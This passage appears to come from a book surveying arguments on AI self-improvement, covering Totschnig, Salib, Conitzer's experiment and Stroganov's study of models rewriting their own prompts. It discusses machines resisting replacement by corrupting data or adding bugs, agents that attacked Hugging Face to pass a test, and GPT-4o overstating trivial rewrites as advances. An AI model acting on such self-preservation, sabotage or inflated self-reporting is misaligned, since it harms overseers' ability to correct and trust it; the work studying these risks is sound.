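In *Fully Autonomous AI*, the philosopher Totschnig (2020) doubts that a general AI would keep its final goal. He opposes what he calls the finality argument. According to this argument, a rational agent judges every action by its final goal, and changing that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it, so the agent will never change it.

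People do sometimes change what they live for, as when someone gives up a political cause to devote herself to her family. Defenders of the finality argument reply that evolution left humans with a muddle of competing motives and no single final goal, whereas engineers can give a machine a well-defined one. Totschnig grants that this is partly right, but his own objection is that an agent's goals depend on how it understands the world.

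An agent's understanding determines what its goal means. Totschnig takes an example from the philosopher Petersen, in which a machine is about to turn the last of the world's paper, and the last people who could use a paper clip, into paper clips. If the machine decides that objects nobody could ever clip anything with wouldn't be paper clips, it has reason to stop.

Engineers could try to prevent this by specifying the alloy, shape and size of the objects. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on theories too. The definition of the metre refers to light, a vacuum and the second, and a scientific revolution could change how we understand all three. We would struggle to carry out an order from a past century that mentioned phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off.

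Totschnig also argues that a general AI would understand that a goal needs a justification. It would know that goals get their force from values, and would adopt only goals that seemed valid in light of values it recognised. He considers this argument incontrovertible, but I find it less convincing than his argument about meaning. A machine could understand that people expect goals to rest on values and still not be moved by this. Humans know that natural selection shaped their desires, but few therefore aim to have as many descendants as possible.

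*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a simpler reason for doubt. Arguments from convergence usually assume that an agent has one overriding goal that determines all its others. Language models adapt to context, and their answers to different prompts can imply different, even inconsistent, values, so it may be unclear which goal an improvement is supposed to serve.

Unstable goals weaken Omohundro's argument but do not reverse it. If the delivery robot expects to care about something else next year, its present goal gives it less reason to improve the abilities it will have then. But a more capable system would be better at pursuing whatever goal it ended up with. Depending on what it cares about now, a machine might value that flexibility, as a student might study mathematics before choosing a career.

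### Why a machine might fear its successor

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that the usual argument for AI risk gives machines as much reason as people to fear building a machine more capable than themselves. That argument rests on the claims that a capable system can have almost any goal, that most goals favour acquiring power and resources, and that alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its maker intends) is hard. Like Chalmers, Salib needs only that machines act as if they were afraid.

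He considers how a paper clip machine, AI1, might try to create a safe successor, AI2:

- AI1 gives AI2 a different job, such as collecting steel. AI2 may then dismantle AI1 for the steel in its hardware.
- AI1 gives AI2 a copy of its own reward function, which counts only the paper clips that the machine itself makes. AI2 then counts only its own paper clips, which makes it a more capable competitor.
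- AI1 has AI2 trained on the very same reward signal, or retrains itself on new data. Even then, the learned goals may differ. Training may have left AI1 with the goal of bending metal into paper clips, while AI2 discovers that casting them is faster and learns to value casting. By AI1's standards, AI2 wastes metal.

In the last case, the shared reward doesn't help, because of goal misgeneralization. AI1 could avoid the problem by passing on its learned goal directly, but that goal is spread across billions of weights, and AI1 may be no better at reading them than people are.

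A machine's behaviour depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning its successor. Salib describes the six possible orders and how dangerous each would be for people.

| Order in which the abilities emerge | What the machine does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves until it sees the risk, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
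| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects a machine to see the risk in improving itself first, then become able to do it, and learn alignment last. To see the risk, it only needs to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself, it also needs advanced skill in machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because far more ways of building a capable system lead to a misaligned one than to an aligned one. He points out that most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody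 has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems get to decide.

He also answers those who expect one of the dangerous orders. If machines are likely to master alignment before they can improve themselves, he argues, then alignment must be easier than it looks, and people should be able to master it too. This is reassuring only if people solve it in time and use the solution, because a method that lets a machine reliably pass on its own goals doesn't make those goals good for us.

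Salib's order is plausible for a machine that understands what it is doing. But systems can also improve by trying many changes and keeping those that raise a score, which requires little understanding of goals. Salib regards improvement by luck as less reliable than deliberate research. He may be right, but trial and error with a good automatic test doesn't rely on luck alone, and much of machine learning works this way. He also cites GPT-4's ability to explain the risk, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, since a model can explain an argument without acting on it.

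A machine that sees a risk will not always avoid it. For a tenfold gain, the delivery robot should upgrade even if it is more likely than not to lose its goal. Salib notes that people tend to switch off old models when better ones arrive, which he thinks gives machines a reason to obstruct human research, for example by corrupting data or adding bugs. But a machine that expects people to replace it next month has little to lose, so it could equally gamble on a successor of its own.

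Some improvements are much less likely than retraining to change a machine's goals. A machine that moves to faster chips, for example, keeps the same weights. Salib accepts that this is relatively low-risk, but he replies that building better hardware might take a semiconductor factory, which people would probably notice, and that running much faster could still change a system's priorities. Needing a factory is a real obstacle, but a machine might rent more computing power instead. By Chalmers's definition, extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence, though he thinks a large increase in speed would have some of the same effects.

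A machine could also copy itself and have the copies work in parallel. Salib objects that if the machine wants "the metal that AI1 bends", each copy would want that metal for itself, so the copies would become rivals. The machine might avoid this by having each copy delete itself after a short task, but it would have to trust the copies to do so.

His argument applies least to a system whose goal is stored in readable form. The planning robot, for example, could easily copy its goal condition into a faster planner. Trained systems would have much less reason to hesitate to improve themselves if they learned to read their own goals, or to build successors that work more like planners.

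### When laboratories supply the aim

Whether a machine would want to improve itself may not matter if people give machines the job of improving AI, as Good expected. Companies are now trying to do that. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) lists several new companies devoted to the idea, including Recursive, and reports that the major AI companies are also thinking seriously about it.

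Conitzer, a computer scientist, tried a small version himself. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could from scratch, and it did so without further help. When he asked it to improve the model, it tried and evaluated many changes, apparently with some success. The new model was far less capable than the system that built it, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether AI can design a better successor, but it does show that a system can carry out many of the steps because someone asked it to. The system showed none of the reluctance that Salib predicts, though a model that small posed little threat to it.

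Researchers use "self-improvement" broadly. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a loop in which a model gathers data, selects from it, updates itself and refines its output. The paper anticipates systems that direct this loop themselves, but its use of the term allows for outside components such as teacher models and automatic evaluators. Researchers set the aim of such a loop when they decide what counts as an improvement.

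An explosion that people drive in this way doesn't need the motivation premise, but it does assume that people will keep asking and that machines won't resist. Salib's paper leaves this possibility open. His definition of self-improvement excludes tools that people use to improve AI, and he calls such tools a serious danger.

| Version of the argument | Who supplies the aim | Does it need the motivation premise? |
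|---|---|---|
| Laboratories ask each generation to design the next | People, every time | No |
| People start the process and leave it running | People, once | Partly, since each successor has to keep working on the aim |
| The process continues after people try to stop it | The machines | Yes, or at least machines that persist in an assigned aim against later orders |
| Any sufficiently intelligent machine starts the process unasked | The machines | Yes, in its strongest form |

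The version in the top row is the easiest to defend, because we have direct evidence of what people in laboratories want. They might still stop, since they can see the danger too, but competition makes stopping harder. At an October 2026 meeting on AI safety that Conitzer attended, some participants described the situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody started the process, but each company or country is better off starting it. Others rejected that description, and whether it fits depends on how each side judges the risk of losing control. The West Point cadets had reasoned about governments in much the same way as the first group.

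It is also unclear how long people would really remain in charge. Conitzer worries that they would approve steps they did not understand because an AI system had argued the steps were safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail who sees that a program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If judges already tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, engineers may well defer to a system that knows more than they do. People would still supply the aim, but their approval would no longer be much of a check.

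If developers reward models for improving other models, this assigned aim might also become a learned one, and the systems could pursue improvement when nobody asked for it, much as the agent in the monster game kept collecting shields. People could also supply such goals deliberately. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that some people might give an AI system the goal of preserving itself because they would be happy for it to replace humanity, and others because they want it to seem more human. In either case, the motivation premise could become true because of how people trained the machines, even if Omohundro is wrong about goals in general.

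Agents can develop goals nobody gave them while doing assigned work, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Those agents were trying to pass a test, not to improve themselves. To rely on the top row of the table, a laboratory would have to show that its systems stop when the assignment ends.

### Models that can rewrite their own instructions

Asking today's models whether they want to change tells us little. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* reports asking ChatGPT in the summer of 2025 how it would like to be different. ChatGPT said it would like a better memory of past conversations. *If Anyone Builds It* doesn't treat this answer as evidence, because language models will also say that they are hungry. It guesses that AI systems don't yet have a preference to be different.

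In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt and could draft a new version, test it in conversations, adopt it or declare that it was finished. In "freedom" mode, Stroganov told the models that they had no assigned goal and could do whatever they liked with the tools, including stopping at once. He asked for a happier version in the second mode and a better one in the third. Each model had three runs in each mode, usually with a limit of 20 rewrites.

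| Model | Stopped by itself: no goal | Stopped by itself: "happier" | Stopped by itself: "better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| All models | 15 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 7 of 18 |

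Without an assigned goal, the models stopped in 15 of 18 runs, often after only a few rewrites. When Stroganov asked for a better version, they stopped in only 7. Grok-4's three runs in that mode ended at a technical limit after 18 or 19 rewrites, so it might have stopped later. The drop from 15 to 7 fits the view that people supply the goal. Stroganov puts more weight on the differences between models, since both Claude models always stopped and GPT-4o almost never did.

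There is some evidence on the other side. Every run that stopped had first adopted at least one rewrite, even in freedom mode, where the models could have left the prompt empty. But Stroganov had put the models in a loop built for rewriting prompts and given them the tools, and a model trained to be helpful may take that as a request. The experiment is therefore not a clean test of whether models would try to improve themselves unprompted.

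A system can also keep rewriting itself without improving. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 rewrites, and the model never marked itself as finished. GPT-4o described its fiftieth rewrite as a remarkable advance, but that rewrite mostly replaced words such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and kept the same eight sections. GPT-4o adopted nearly every draft it wrote in the study, while Claude Opus 4.5 rejected about 72% of its drafts. If we counted only rewrites, we would conclude that GPT-4o had the stronger drive to improve itself, when it may have been worse at detecting that nothing had changed.

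The models changed only their prompts, not their weights, and all of them date from 2025 or earlier. Freedom mode also gave them no final goal that a better prompt could serve, so it doesn't test Omohundro's claim that systems improve themselves as a means to something else. A closer test would give a model tasks of different lengths and a time-consuming way to get better at them that the instructions don't mention. If the model improved itself only when the task was long enough to make up for the time spent, it would be treating self-improvement as an intermediate goal.
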